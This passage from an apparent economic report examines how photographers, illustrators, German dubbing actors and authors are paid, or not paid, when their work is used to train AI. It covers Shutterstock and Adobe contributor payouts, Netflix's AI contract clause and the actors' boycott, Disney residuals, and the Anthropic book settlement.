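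Shutterstock's data revenue then fell to $21.0 million in the first quarter of 2026, 47 percent less than a year earlier, which the company blamed partly on the timing of deliveries. In the third quarter it was $15.8 million, a drop of 76 percent, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. A 20 percent share would give contributors at most $3.2 million for the quarter, or half a cent per picture.

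Large deals can distort a single quarter's results, so the fall may be less severe than these two figures suggest. secwatch.observer also gives a revenue total of $594.9 million, apparently for the first nine months of 2026. This implies about $222 million in the second quarter, more than in the first or third. If Content revenue that quarter was between its first- and third-quarter levels, the data line would have brought in $44 million to $64 million. The data line's nine-month total would then be about $80 million to $100 million, against $173 million in the same months of 2025.

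Shutterstock's chief executive, Paul Hennessy, said in April 2026 that the company had many large data deals in preparation. If so, a few of them could restore the revenue. But revenue would also fall this much if the largest developers had already bought the archive and now needed only additions to it. Kaptur cites a projection that AI licensing would reach $250 million by 2027, which now looks optimistic. Shutterstock has begun to emphasise services such as creating and labelling data to order. Revenue from those services would go to the people who do the new work, not necessarily to photographers whose pictures are already in the library.

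### Adobe, Getty and the failed merger

Adobe trained the first commercial version of Firefly, its image generator, on pictures from its library Adobe Stock as well as openly licensed and out-of-copyright material. Contributors can't opt out of the training, which Adobe says its existing terms allowed. It pays them a yearly bonus, and paid the fourth on September 17, 2026. The amount depends on how many of a contributor's works Adobe considered for training in the previous year, and on how many licences those works sold. Adobe doesn't publish the formula or the total. It says that it pays the bonus at its own discretion, and it makes no promise about future years.

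Adobe normally lets contributors withdraw money once they have earned $25. After the 2026 bonus, it lowered the minimum to $1 for three months for everyone who received it. Adobe probably did this because many of the bonuses were too small for their recipients to withdraw otherwise.

Getty Images, which owns iStock (formerly iStockphoto), launched an image generator trained on its own library in 2023 and promised contributors a share of the revenue each year. There is little evidence about the payments. Rotenberg, a working stock photographer, called the pledge "Still Unfulfilled" in the title of a 2024 post on his blog, *Alexandre Rotenberg's Brutally Honest Guide to Stock Photography & Footage*.

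Getty and Shutterstock agreed in January 2025 to a merger that valued the combined company at $3.7 billion. American regulators cleared it without conditions. The British competition authority had no concerns about stock pictures, but it did about the supply of news and celebrity photographs in the United Kingdom. Shutterstock said that selling its businesses in those areas would probably have satisfied the regulator, but Getty refused and ended the merger (Dina, 2026, *Getty scraps $3.7bn Shutterstock merger over UK conditions*; Ray, 2026, *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*). By then the two companies' combined market value was less than $800 million (杨, 2026, *Getty Images 与 Shutterstock 合并计划告吹*, "Getty Images and Shutterstock merger plan falls through").

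The collapse of the merger could help or hurt photographers. A single company would have faced less competition for their work and might have cut their share further. But it might also have charged AI developers more. With two companies, a developer that finds one library too expensive can go to the other, which may hold many of the same pictures. Photographers would have gained from a higher price only if the company had shared the extra revenue with them.

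### Did image generators take sales from artists?

Two economic studies with similar methods seem to reach opposite conclusions. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) is based on the theft of an image generator from the company NovelAI. Hackers stole it in October 2022, three days after its launch, and released it online. The generator drew in the style of Japanese animation, and people in China, who previously had little access to such tools, could suddenly use one for free.

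The researchers collected 197,068 orders placed from January 2022 to February 2023 on Mihuashi, a Chinese website where customers commission artists. They compared "tachie", full-length drawings of animated characters, with wallpapers, which they thought the generator was unlikely to draw well. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected market from the change in the affected one. If tachie prices had fallen by 50 yuan while wallpaper prices had risen by 10, the estimated effect would be a fall of 60 yuan.

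Zhang and colleagues report that the generator reduced the average price by 64 percent, while orders rose by 121 percent and total revenue by 56 percent. These figures come from equations that use logarithms, so they are close to percentage changes only when they are small. An exact conversion gives a price fall of 47 percent and increases of 235 percent in orders and 76 percent in revenue.

Suppose ten customers a week had each paid 1,000 yuan for a drawing. After the leak, about 33 customers a week would each pay 526 yuan, raising weekly revenue from 10,000 to about 17,600 yuan. An artist who drew everything by hand would need more than three times as long to fill the orders. Earnings per hour would rise only if the generator cut the time for each drawing by nearly half. The study didn't measure working time.

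Most of the growth came from people who wanted pictures for personal use. Companies that commissioned work for commercial use paid about 9 percent less per order and placed about 48 percent more orders. Artists who had registered before the leak completed 97 percent of orders afterward, but the researchers couldn't see which artists used the generator or whether a few of them received most of the new orders.

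The evidence is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues compared only two categories, so something else that affected one of them in the same months, such as a new game that made people want character drawings, could explain the result. Two categories are also too few to estimate margins of error, so the near-zero margins they report are unreliable. The prices are the minimum budgets that customers posted, and customers completed only about a third of the orders, though revenue from completed orders also rose. The data end less than five months after the leak, when image generators were far less capable than they are now.

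Goldberg and Lam studied the stock platform mentioned earlier, which announced in December 2022 that contributors could sell AI-generated pictures if they labelled them. It still banned such pictures from its editorial content, which includes most pictures of brands. Goldberg and Lam compared 1,445 ordinary keywords, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names. Because of the labels, they could separately count the pictures and sales of people who worked without AI.

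A revised version of the study, *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg 2026), reports that the policy raised total sales by 82 percent but reduced sales of pictures made without AI by 28 percent. The number of active artists who did not use AI fell by 29 percent, and they produced 15 percent fewer new pictures. The earlier version found a similar fall in the number of artists but a smaller rise in total sales, of 39 percent.

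Sales fell about as much as the number of artists did, which suggests that those who remained sold roughly as many pictures each as before. But to do so, they had to produce about 20 percent more new pictures each. Much of the loss therefore fell on people who stopped selling such work, although some of them may have switched to AI pictures. Goldberg and Lam conclude that the artists who left had produced lower-quality work, measured by how well a picture's features predicted sales before the change.

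Photographers of people had some protection. The platform requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, which may make AI pictures of people riskier to sell. The earlier estimates suggest that in markets for pictures of people, about 20 percent of artists working without AI left, compared with 24 percent in other markets. Goldberg found that AI pictures tended to resemble one another and that artists working without AI moved into niches.

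This study has weaknesses too. Goldberg and Lam could see only whether a picture had ever sold, so they missed repeat sales. Photographers who gave up ordinary subjects may have moved to brands, which would blur the comparison. Customers could also use other image generators directly by then, so those generators, rather than the platform's new policy, may have caused some of the fall in sales of human-made pictures.

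### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that customers bought more pictures once AI made them cheaper or more varied. They differ mainly in which artists they could track. Zhang and colleagues grouped artists by when they had registered, so someone who switched to the generator on the first day still counted as an established artist. Goldberg and Lam counted pictures made without AI, so the same person would have counted as a loss. In both markets, artists who adopt AI can gain while those who don't lose out.

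A customer on Mihuashi describes a character, chooses an artist and may ask for changes, so a person who can operate the generator and correct its mistakes still has a service to sell. A stock customer searches for a finished picture and takes the first good one. Prices on Mihuashi could fall and attract people who had never commissioned a drawing, but the stock platform kept its prices fixed, so the extra pictures mostly reduced each picture's chance of selling.

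The stock study is the better guide for displaced photographers because it covers the same kind of work over a longer period. Something similar seems to be happening with books. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* that self-published novels containing substantial AI text took a growing share of Amazon sales because so many were published.

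### Data income against lost sales

Suppose a photographer has 10,000 pictures on Shutterstock that sell at the average rate of 0.74 downloads each a year. If the company earns $1.74 from each download and pays the photographer 30 percent, the photographer earns about $3,850 a year. A fall of 28 percent, as in the stock study, would cost the photographer about $1,080 a year.

The fund would have covered at most $660 of this in 2025, and only if the entire data line had come from data licences. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, it would cover about $200 a year. At Kneschke's median, two payments a year would bring in $138, or about an eighth of the loss. A photographer who had lost all sales would also have to replace the remaining $2,770, and data income wouldn't rise to cover it.

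Contributors as a group, again assuming that they receive 30 percent of Content revenue and 20 percent of the data line, would have earned about $59 million from ordinary licences and at most $13 million from data in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they would have earned $47 million and $3 million. Their combined income would have fallen by about $21 million, with nearly half of the drop coming from data, so data payments didn't make up for falling sales in that period.

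AI may not explain all of the fall in ordinary licences. Shutterstock attributes it to difficulty attracting new customers, and Kaptur notes that neither Shutterstock nor Getty has explicitly blamed AI. Shutterstock earned about $1.74 per download in both quarters, but downloads fell from 111.7 million to 90.9 million and subscribers from 1,060,000 to 890,000. Some customers are probably making their own pictures instead.

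Adobe's Firefly bonus depends partly on recent licences, so it shrinks when a photographer's sales do. Someone whose pictures no longer sell may get very little, even if Firefly was trained on thousands of them. Shutterstock's fund does not depend on sales, so a photographer who has left the trade can keep 10,000 pictures in the library and still receive a share whenever a developer buys a dataset that includes them. That makes it the fairer scheme for displaced photographers, although each new upload by someone else can reduce their share of the next payment.

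## Dubbing: fees, residuals and the German dispute with Netflix

Shutterstock pays photographers at least a little when it sells their pictures as training data. Netflix's German dubbing contracts let the company use actors' recordings to improve its AI systems but provide no payment for that permission. Since January 2026 many German dubbing actors have refused to sign, and some have lost roles they had voiced before. Germany's dubbing trade is informative because German law gives performers a claim to further payment when a work does unusually well, and the actors' union has agreements with Disney and Netflix about that payment.

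### How studios pay for dubbing

A distributor or streaming service commissions a dubbing studio, which hires an actor for each role. The studio divides the dialogue into takes, passages of a sentence or two, and the actor records them one at a time while watching the scene. German studios typically pay a small fee for each visit and a few euros for each take. If the fee is €50 and the rate is €4 a take, an actor who records 300 takes in two visits earns €1,300, and one who records ten in a single visit earns €90.

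A dubbing actor's fee normally covers both the work and the transfer of rights, as the base fee does under Disney's 2025 agreement with the German actors' union BFFS (Bundesverband Schauspiel). The fee is therefore close to a buyout. The actor earns the same €1,300 however many people watch the film, unless the law or an agreement adds a residual.

In the same agreement, Disney promises to take reasonable steps to make its studios follow collective rules on base fees, if unions and companies agree on any. That implies that none existed in 2025. In the United States, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA has an agreement with Netflix for dubbing foreign productions into English and Spanish, which its *Netflix Dubbing Agreement Overview* summarises. American union agreements set pay scales, so old agreements can be used to track pay over decades. Musicians, for example, earned $41.25 for a recording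 session in 1946. German dubbing actors negotiate with each studio, so it is hard to tell whether their fees have kept up with inflation.

The number of people who make a living from dubbing is also uncertain. The German speakers' association VDS (Verband Deutscher Sprecher:innen) accepts only professionals and has fewer than 700 members, according to heise online's *Netflix Dubbing*. BFFS has more than 4,300, but it also represents actors who work on screen. Neither figure shows how many people dub films now or did twenty years ago.

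### The right to a share of a success

Section 32 of the German Copyright Act gives creators a right to fair pay for the rights they grant, and lets them demand a higher fee if their contract pays less. Under Section 32a, they can demand a further share if their pay is disproportionately low compared with what the work has earned. They can also claim this share from a company that acquired the rights later, so a dubbing actor can claim from Disney even though a studio in Berlin signed the contract.

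Both sections apply to performers as well as authors. In *Gutachterliche Überprüfung des „Rechtsgutachtens Netflix AI Training“ der Kanzlei Spirit Legal* ("Expert review of the law firm Spirit Legal's 'Legal opinion on Netflix AI training'"), Wandtke explains that German courts treat dubbing actors as performers because they act the scenes again with their voices. Courts generally don't extend this protection to people who read the news or speak in advertisements, so a dubbing actor who switches to commercials usually loses the claim to a residual.

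Marcus Off, the German voice of Johnny Depp's Jack Sparrow in the first three *Pirates of the Caribbean* films, earned a little over €9,000 for all three and sued Disney for a further share. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that dubbing a leading role could be a large enough contribution to support such a claim. In 2016, after another actor had taken over the role, an appeal court in Berlin awarded Off about €180,000 including interest, nearly twenty times his original fee.

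Few dubbing actors could repeat this. A lawsuit takes years, the actor first has to find out what the film earned, and the defendant may be one of the largest buyers of dubbing in the country. The law therefore encourages unions and companies to agree on joint pay rules. Wandtke points out that payments under such rules count as fair by law, which prevents larger individual claims, and that courts can also use the rules to judge fair pay for actors who don't belong to the union. Under a joint rule, actors give up a small chance of a large award but receive a modest payment without having to sue.

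### What Disney pays

Disney's agreement with BFFS covers films that open in German cinemas from 2025 to 2027. Disney pays each dubbing actor a percentage of the base fee that rises with the number of tickets sold for the German version in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, normally in the first four months. For Disney, Pixar, Marvel, Lucasfilm and 20th Century films released in 2026, the payment starts at 9.7% of the base fee for more than one million tickets and reaches 166% for more than twelve million. Actors with fewer than 100 takes receive flat sums instead, unless the film sells more than 2.5 million tickets. Ensemble members receive a single payment of €25.

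The table applies these rules to a 2026 film with assumed base fees.

| Role and assumed base fee | Just over 1 million tickets | Just over 2 million | Just over 4 million | Just over 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, €3,000 | €291 | €998 | €2,850 | €4,980 |
| Supporting role with more than 100 takes, €600 | €58 | €200 | €570 | €996 |
| Small role, €150 | €30 | €105 | €143 | €249 |
| Ensemble | €25 | €25 | €25 | €25 |

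A Disney film that sells fewer than a million tickets in those countries pays no residual. For films from Searchlight, Disney's label for smaller productions, residuals start at 300,000 tickets. A hit can roughly double what a lead earns from a film, but even in 2027 Disney will pay at most 175 percent of the base fee. At that rate, Off would have received about €16,000 for his three films instead of €180,000, but everyone else in those casts would have received something without suing.

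The payment also settles claims for later uses such as television and home video. It settles claims for streaming on Disney+ only until the agreement ends or until three years after the film first appears there, whichever is later. According to a note in the agreement, Disney wanted a permanent settlement and BFFS wanted one that ended with the agreement. Actors also waive their individual rights to information about a film's earnings, in exchange for Disney's yearly statement of ticket sales.

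The agreement doesn't mention AI training. Its residuals would offer little protection if AI took over some of the work, because Disney calculates them from the base fee. If competition from AI voices halved a lead actor's fee, the residual would halve too, and an actor Disney stopped hiring would receive nothing from new films.

### Early sales to AI developers

Dubbing actors and narrators had begun selling recordings for AI voices before any of these terms existed. Few prices have been reported, but in 2023 the Buenos Aires client offered about $52 for 10,000 recorded words. If a take averages ten words, that is 1,000 takes at about five cents each. At the assumed German rate of €4 a take, a studio would pay €4,000 for the same number. Dubbing probably pays less in Argentina than in Germany, so the gap between the offer and local fees would have been smaller.

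Such recordings were of limited use for dubbing, since the clients often wanted isolated words or plain sentences. A system that dubs films has to reproduce fear, sarcasm or exhaustion in another language and fit the words to the length of the original line. A streaming service already owns recordings of actors doing this. For every dubbed series, it has the original performance and a professional performance of the same scenes in each dubbed language, recorded in a studio and matched to the picture. It has already paid for these recordings, so it can train on them without hiring anyone.

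Some of this material is old enough that copyright law no longer requires the performers' consent. German protection for a performance ends 50 years after publication, and Wandtke notes that dubbing for films published before 1975 is generally free to use in this respect. The actors or their heirs may still have personality rights, which protect a recognisable voice for the performer's lifetime and, in its commercial aspects, for ten years afterwards. Those rights would help more against copying a famous voice than against using old recordings to teach a model how people speak.

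### The Netflix agreement clause by clause

In December 2023, Netflix, BFFS and other parties agreed on joint pay rules for dubbing, which introduced residuals. On April 30, 2025, Netflix and BFFS alone added rules on AI, which BFFS published as *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (2025) ("Netflix AI rules for dubbing actors"). They also signed a parallel supplement for screen actors. The dubbing rules are included in the standard contract between the studio and the actor, which Netflix calls the Assignment of Rights agreement, so they also cover actors who aren't BFFS members.

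The rules require any use of the recordings, with or without AI, to comply with copyright, personality and data protection law, but they leave the legal exceptions to those rights intact. European copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, and whether it covers AI training remains unclear, according to 林 (2026) in *Netflix調高德語配音分潤 未設防AI訓練再掀產業爭議* ("Netflix raises German dubbing residuals; lack of safeguards on AI training reignites industry dispute"). Clause K 3 a covers particular uses.

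Paragraph (i) covers digital editing. The studio and Netflix may edit a recording as they see fit if the dialogue stays essentially as recorded or as scripted. They may also make changes that a particular market requires, such as softer language for an airline version. Ordinary work on timing, pitch, noise or lip movements needs no further permission. Any other digital change to the dialogue requires the actor's separate and express consent.

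Paragraph (ii) requires the actor's separate and express consent for digital replicas. It applies when Netflix or the studio generates a voice wholly or partly from the actor's recordings, intends it to sound like the actor's natural voice and succeeds, and uses it for a character outside the work the actor agreed to do, even if that character appears in the same production. Paragraph (iii) requires the same consent for synthetic voices that correspond to no real person, if their makers used the actor's recordings or voice to create them.

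Paragraph (iv) excludes "traditional AI", such as established visual effects software. Under paragraph (v), the actor grants whatever consent is needed to use the recordings so that Netflix can operate, optimise, improve and secure the quality of its own powerful AI systems. A closing sentence keeps the consent requirements in paragraphs (i) to (iii) intact.

Suppose an actor voices a detective in one series. The rules would apply as follows:

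| What Netflix wants to do | Paragraph | Does it need the actor's separate consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a swear word for an airline version | (i) | No |
| Generate new lines for the detective that change the scene's meaning | (i) | Yes |
| Use a copy of the actor's voice for a villain in another film | (ii) | Yes |
| Blend the actor's voice with nine others for that villain | (iii) | Yes, from all ten |
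| Use the recordings to improve an AI system | (v) | No, because the standard contract already contains it |

None of these paragraphs specifies a payment. 林 reports that Netflix has to pay for using replicas and synthetic voices, but the 2025 text has no such provision. BFFS has acknowledged that it hasn't yet settled pay rules for AI uses, according to BABL AI's *German Voice Actors Boycott Netflix Over AI Training Clause in New Contracts*, which draws on a Reuters report. The lack of pay terms matters less for replicas, because an actor who can refuse a replica can also demand payment for agreeing to it. Actors can refuse training only by turning down the role.

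The two kinds of consent may also conflict. Suppose Netflix trains a speech model on recordings by 500 actors, as paragraph (v) permits, and the model then produces a voice that resembles none of them. If creating that voice counts as using all 500 actors' recordings, paragraph (iii) requires consent from every one of them, and any actor could block almost any AI voice that comes out of the training. If only recordings that go directly into making a particular voice count, Netflix may need no consent at all, and paragraph (iii) protects the actors very little. Under Wandtke's account, nobody may create or use AI voices without consent from the people whose recordings went into them, which is closer to the first reading.

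### The boycott

The German actress Vivien Faber wrote on Threads that German dubbing actors had refused to work for Netflix since the beginning of January 2026. heise online's *Dispute over AI clause* reported that the voice actors' association VDS objected to a clause that transferred rights for AI training without setting any payment. The association wanted consent to be voluntary and not a condition of getting the job, and said Netflix had ignored its repeated offers to negotiate. The boycott affects productions for which Netflix commissions the dubbing itself, because films and series it buys from others often come with a German soundtrack.

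Slator's *German Voice Actors Challenge Netflix Over AI Dubbing* quotes a statement in which the VDS welcomed Netflix as the first streaming service to deal with AI openly in its contracts. The VDS said that this made the rejection of its concerns more disappointing.

Netflix replied in a letter to the actors that they had misunderstood how it would use the recordings, and invited the VDS to informal talks. According to BABL AI, the association said Netflix had warned that some titles might appear in Germany with subtitles instead of dubbing if the boycott continued. Netflix confirmed sending the letter and said it took the concerns seriously. A feature by the online retailer Galaxus reports that Netflix told the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk it didn't plan to automate voices without explicit consent.

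Going without dubbing would also hurt Netflix. The voice actress Ranja Bonalana told a German computer magazine in 2025 that Netflix hadn't wanted to dub at all when it entered the German market, and that this approach had failed spectacularly. Viewers in Germany are used to hearing films in German, and many know a foreign star by one German voice.

Netflix has so far mostly replaced the actors who refuse its AI clause. In the animated *Stranger Things: Tales From '85*, other actors replaced Peter Flechtner and Carlotta Pahl as Hopper and Eleven. Viewers complained under the YouTube trailer, according to a later heise online report also titled *Dispute over AI clause*. For the fourth season of *Lupin*, that report expected new voices for both leads, whose previous German actors, Sascha Rotermund and Anne Helm, were reportedly refusing to sign. Peters (2026), in *Netflix schafft sich ab* ("Netflix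 is abolishing itself"), reported in late November that Netflix had replaced German voices in *Lupin* and *The Diplomat*. Natascha Geisler was Jennifer Lopez's German voice until Geisler refused an AI clause, according to TV-Media's *Ärger mit Netflix* ("Trouble with Netflix").

Several Netflix productions also appeared without a German soundtrack. Schock (2026), in *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt* ("Netflix pays speakers more, the AI dispute remains"), mentions a VDS estimate that about two thirds of speakers refuse to work on Netflix's terms. Nobody has independently checked this estimate. If it is roughly right, Netflix has lost some soundtracks and familiar voices to the boycott, but the remaining third of speakers has been enough to keep most of its German dubbing going.

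The VDS complained to the Federal Cartel Office, arguing that Netflix's contract forces voice actors to hand over sweeping rights, including for AI training. Several voice actors also complained to Berlin's data protection commissioner. In early November, dpa-AFX's *Synchronsprecher will gegen Netflix wegen Stimme in KI-Training klagen* (2026) ("Dubbing actor wants to sue Netflix over voice in AI training") reported that the dubbing actor Matti Klemm planned to sue the company. According to 林, the civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte and the law firm Spirit Legal support Klemm, who intends to file by the end of the year.

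### The two legal opinions

Spirit Legal had already found central clauses of the contract invalid or unlawful in an opinion for the VDS dated February 9, 2026. BFFS then commissioned Wandtke, an emeritus professor of copyright law at Humboldt University in Berlin, to review that opinion. Wandtke finished on March 30 and rejected nearly all of its conclusions. Each opinion was written for one side of the dispute. VDS members criticised Wandtke's seat on BFFS's advisory board, although BFFS says that the board takes no instructions and that Wandtke played no part in the negotiations. Spirit Legal now supports Klemm's planned lawsuit.

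Spirit Legal argues that paragraph (v) is too vague, because a valid transfer of rights has to name a clearly defined use and "improving" AI systems isn't one. Wandtke replies that German copyright law has no such requirement. Courts interpret an unclear contract narrowly, so in case of doubt the rights stay with the performer, but they don't strike the clause out. Wandtke cites a 2013 decision in a case brought by the dubbing actors' association that later became part of BFFS. The Federal Court of Justice refused to invalidate contracts merely because they transferred more rights than their purpose required. Wandtke concedes that the law hasn't yet settled how to define AI training as a use.

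Spirit Legal also considers the clause unclear under the rules on standard business terms, which can invalidate terms that people can't understand or that disadvantage them unfairly. Wandtke objects that these rules treat collectively negotiated terms differently, and that Spirit Legal's opinion ignored this. A court might well disagree with both, because the actors refusing to sign had no say in what BFFS negotiated.

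The lawyers also disagree about whether paragraph (v) undermines the consent requirements in (ii) and (iii). Spirit Legal argues that actors whose recordings have trained a model can't tell when a synthetic voice draws on them, so the right to refuse is worth little in practice. The experiments on tracing AI-generated music support part of this concern, since none of the methods tested could reliably identify the works behind an output. Wandtke points to the sentence that keeps the consent requirements intact, and to the actors' right under European data protection law to ask what personal data a company holds about them.

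Wandtke even argues that the training clause makes it easier to enforce the ban on unauthorised voices. A German court won't order a company to explain itself on suspicion alone. Netflix might release a film with only synthetic German voices a few months after an actor has recorded for the company. If the contract allows training, the actor can point to a concrete link between the recordings and the voices, and the court may then expect Netflix to explain how it made the voices. Without the clause, the claim might look like guesswork. But an actor who had never consented to training would have less need of this argument, because any use of the recordings in a model could itself be a breach.

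The two sides are closer on data protection. Wandtke agrees that processing a voice for AI training can produce biometric data, which European law protects more strictly than other personal information. But he argues that the strictest rules apply only when a company processes the data to identify someone, whereas dubbing uses a voice to play a character. Wandtke also notes that Netflix stopped using an arbitration clause that was the basis for part of Spirit Legal's criticism, a change BFFS had announced in January.

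Wandtke criticizes Spirit Legal's competition law argument because the firm asserts that speakers depend on Netflix but does not define the market or measure Netflix's share of it. The VDS has since raised the question of dependence with the cartel office, which can demand the figures.

Much of the disagreement arises because Wandtke and the VDS compare the contract with different alternatives. Wandtke compares it with having no agreement, in which case German law would give actors no specific right to object to a synthetic voice that resembles nobody. Against that alternative, paragraphs (ii) and (iii) are a clear gain. The VDS compares it with a contract that has the same protections but also lets actors refuse training, which makes paragraph (v) a loss. Both can be right, since Wandtke's review explicitly doesn't assess the whole contract on its own merits.

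### The deal of November 2026

In November, Netflix and BFFS agreed on higher residuals from January 1, 2027. The union's announcement gave no amounts. The trade news service DWDL, whose figures Schock takes from heise online, reports that the yearly pool rises 58 percent, from €475,000 to €750,000. Series receive 82.5 percent of it and films the rest. The money goes to the casts of the year's 15 most successful series and 15 most successful films, with about €71,000 for the top series.

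These figures imply that series share €618,750, an average of €41,250 each, and films share €131,250, an average of €8,750 each. The reports don't explain how a cast divides its money, so the table shows what each speaker would receive if the shares were equal.

| | 20 speakers | 50 speakers | 100 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top series (€71,000) | €3,550 | €1,420 | €710 |
| Average series among the 15 (€41,250) | €2,063 | €825 | €413 |
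| Average film among the 15 (€8,750) | €438 | €175 | €88 |

Dividing the pool according to the number of takes each actor speaks would favour the leads. If one actor speaks 15 percent of the takes in the top series, that actor receives €10,650, and the other 49 actors in a cast of 50 receive about €1,230 each on average. A lead with the same share of takes in an average top-15 series would receive about €6,200. The lead's bonus is substantial, but it depends on the series staying in the top 15, below which actors receive nothing from the pool, and on Netflix continuing to hire the actor for new series.

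Because Netflix's pool is fixed at €750,000, each speaker's share also depends on how well other productions do, which isn't the case at Disney. If Netflix's German audience doubled, the pool would stay the same until the parties negotiated a new figure. But Netflix pays out the pool every year regardless of viewership, while a poor year in cinemas could leave Disney's dubbing actors with almost nothing.

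Netflix will also pay the employer's contributions to Pensionskasse Rundfunk, a pension fund for broadcasting workers, for the dubbing it commissions itself. Netflix says it is the first streaming service to do so. For most speakers this may be worth more than the residual, because it doesn't depend on a hit. If the contribution were 7 percent of the fee, a speaker who earns €15,000 a year from Netflix dubbing would get €1,050 a year towards a pension, more than an equal share of the residual for an average series with 50 speakers.

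The deal leaves the AI rules of 2025 unchanged and doesn't mention payment for training. Even if the whole increase of €275,000 were compensation for training, it would average only about €183 for each of 1,500 shares (30 productions with 50 speakers each). It would also go to the wrong people, since Netflix can learn as much from the recordings for a series that failed as from those for a hit.

### Whether to sign

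BFFS urges its members to keep working for Netflix. It argues that paragraphs (ii) and (iii) protect actors better than the law does, but only those who work for Netflix. Actors who refuse lose their roles, fees and any residuals, while Netflix gives the parts to someone else. The union also considers it short-sighted to believe that a boycott can stop AI. Among the actors it quotes in support is Marcus Off, who once had to sue for a share of a film's success. He says that without the union's contract there would be no AI rules at Netflix and no residuals.

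Experiments on training data strengthen this case, because one actor's recordings make no measurable difference to a large speech model. Suppose an actor earns €40,000 a year, including €12,000 from Netflix. By refusing to sign, the actor loses that €12,000 a year, while Netflix loses perhaps twenty hours of speech that it can easily replace. If AI dubbing arrives anyway, an actor who signed has at least earned the money in the meantime and kept a right to refuse a copy of their voice.

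The VDS argues that the recordings may help build a system that replaces the actors who made them, and that actors should be able to decide on this use separately from accepting a role. A role takes a few days in the studio, but a company can't easily remove a recording's influence from a model trained on it, so an actor who signs today to keep a part can't undo that decision when the consequences become clearer. The clause also pays actors nothing for this permission. Once many actors have accepted that, other streaming services will have little reason to offer more.

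The same experiments support the VDS on one point. If each actor's recordings are worth so little to Netflix, the company could let individuals refuse without losing much. Its insistence on consent suggests that it values having permission for everything it records, perhaps because sorting out which recordings it may use would be expensive, or because one recording without clear permission could expose a whole model to legal claims. In that case, actors who bargained together could charge for their consent, even though no single voice is essential.

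The boycott has shown that actors with familiar roles have some leverage over Netflix. Viewers noticed when Hopper and Eleven sounded different. A model trained on thousands of other German speakers can't replace an actor whom viewers associate with a character unless it copies that actor's voice, and the contract requires consent for that. Actors who voice a shopkeeper or a police officer in one episode don't have this leverage. In July, industry representatives told the Stuttgarter Zeitung (*Schafft KI Synchronsprecher ab?*, "Will AI abolish dubbing actors?") that AI wasn't ready to take over yet, but that this could change quickly. AI will probably take over the small parts first, because viewers are less likely to miss those voices.

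## Prices paid for individual voices, faces, books and footage

Sellers of books, music, video, voices and faces have agreed prices, but these are hard to compare because one fee may buy a year's use of a face and another may buy permanent use. The dispute over Netflix's German dubbing doesn't show what a developer would pay for one person's recordings, because Netflix pays the actors nothing specifically for AI training.

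### Books, music and video

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list prices for several kinds of existing work. In November 2024 Microsoft licensed non-fiction books from the publisher HarperCollins for $5,000 a title, which the publisher and the author split equally. In the same year, European developers of music generators paid €0.30 to €2 a track for songs from independent musicians. In January 2025 OpenAI and Meta were buying unpublished footage from video creators at $1 to $4 a minute, for a total of about $5 million.

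None of these deals was exclusive, so the sellers could license the same work again, but most would have little to sell. A composer who finishes two tracks a week has about 1,000 after ten years, and one buyer would pay €300 to €2,000 for all of them. A non-fiction author might need a year or more to write another book and would receive $2,500 for it.

Video creators earn more for their effort, because they have already shot the footage and had no other use for it. Someone with 100 unused hours would receive $6,000 to $24,000 from one buyer. But that sale uses up an archive that may have taken years to build, and a creator who adds two unused hours a month would receive only $1,440 to $5,760 for the next year's footage.

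Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled their list from public announcements, company filings and news reports, and consider it incomplete but representative. It probably isn't representative of what individuals receive, because small deals, such as a $300 recording session, are rarely announced. The list also stops in 2025, before the Chinese trade in faces described below.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count seven deals in 24 that pay the original creator, but that count needs some care. The 24 include Salesforce's $8 billion purchase of the software company Informatica, a $14.3 billion stake in the data company Scale AI, and sales of satellite images and patient records. They mark eight entries as paying creators, which fits the count of seven only if it leaves out the Anthropic settlement. They say the other 17 reward only intermediaries, but they mark just nine as paying creators nothing. The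 rest are unclear, partly compensated or not really data sales. The nine do include the largest creative deals on the list, with News Corp and Reddit.

### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment to writers so far is a $1.5 billion settlement from Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Three authors had sued the company for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. A federal court in California gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026.

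Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation by the writer Courtney Milan that about $1.378 billion remains after legal fees and expenses, or $3,127.28 for each of the 440,490 books claimed. If a publisher still holds rights in the book, the default is an equal split, which leaves the author about $1,564. Authors who have regained their rights keep the full amount. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles in the settlement and stands to receive about $21 million.

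Anthropic's copyright payments began in the week of November 23. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, puts the first instalment at $2,203.56 a book, about 70 percent of the total. The rest will follow once Anthropic has made its last deposit.

The settlement's payment of $3,000 per book is not a licence fee, though it is sometimes described as the price of a book. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that the payment settles only claims about Anthropic's copying up to August 25, 2025. The company must destroy the pirated files and gets no permission for future use, which a licence would give. Anthropic has also stated that none of its commercially released models trained on those files. If so, the payment compensates authors for illegal copying and does not measure what their books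 would add to a model.

The amount reflects copyright law and the risks of a trial. American courts can award as little as $750 a work for ordinary infringement and as much as $150,000 for wilful infringement. For the 482,460 works on the settlement list, that comes to between $362 million and $72 billion. The judge noted that a trial could also have left the authors with nothing. Every work on the list receives the same share, regardless of its sales or how useful it would be to a developer.

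The payment per book also depended on how many people filed claims, because the total was fixed. By some estimates, fewer than a tenth of eligible people usually file claims in class actions. If people had claimed only a tenth of the listed books, each claimed book would have brought about $28,600.

The settlement could still affect market prices. A developer that expects to pay thousands of dollars for each pirated book has more reason to buy a licence. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out are now suing for more. But a writer can't expect another such payment unless a company illegally copies their books again.

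### Voice marketplaces

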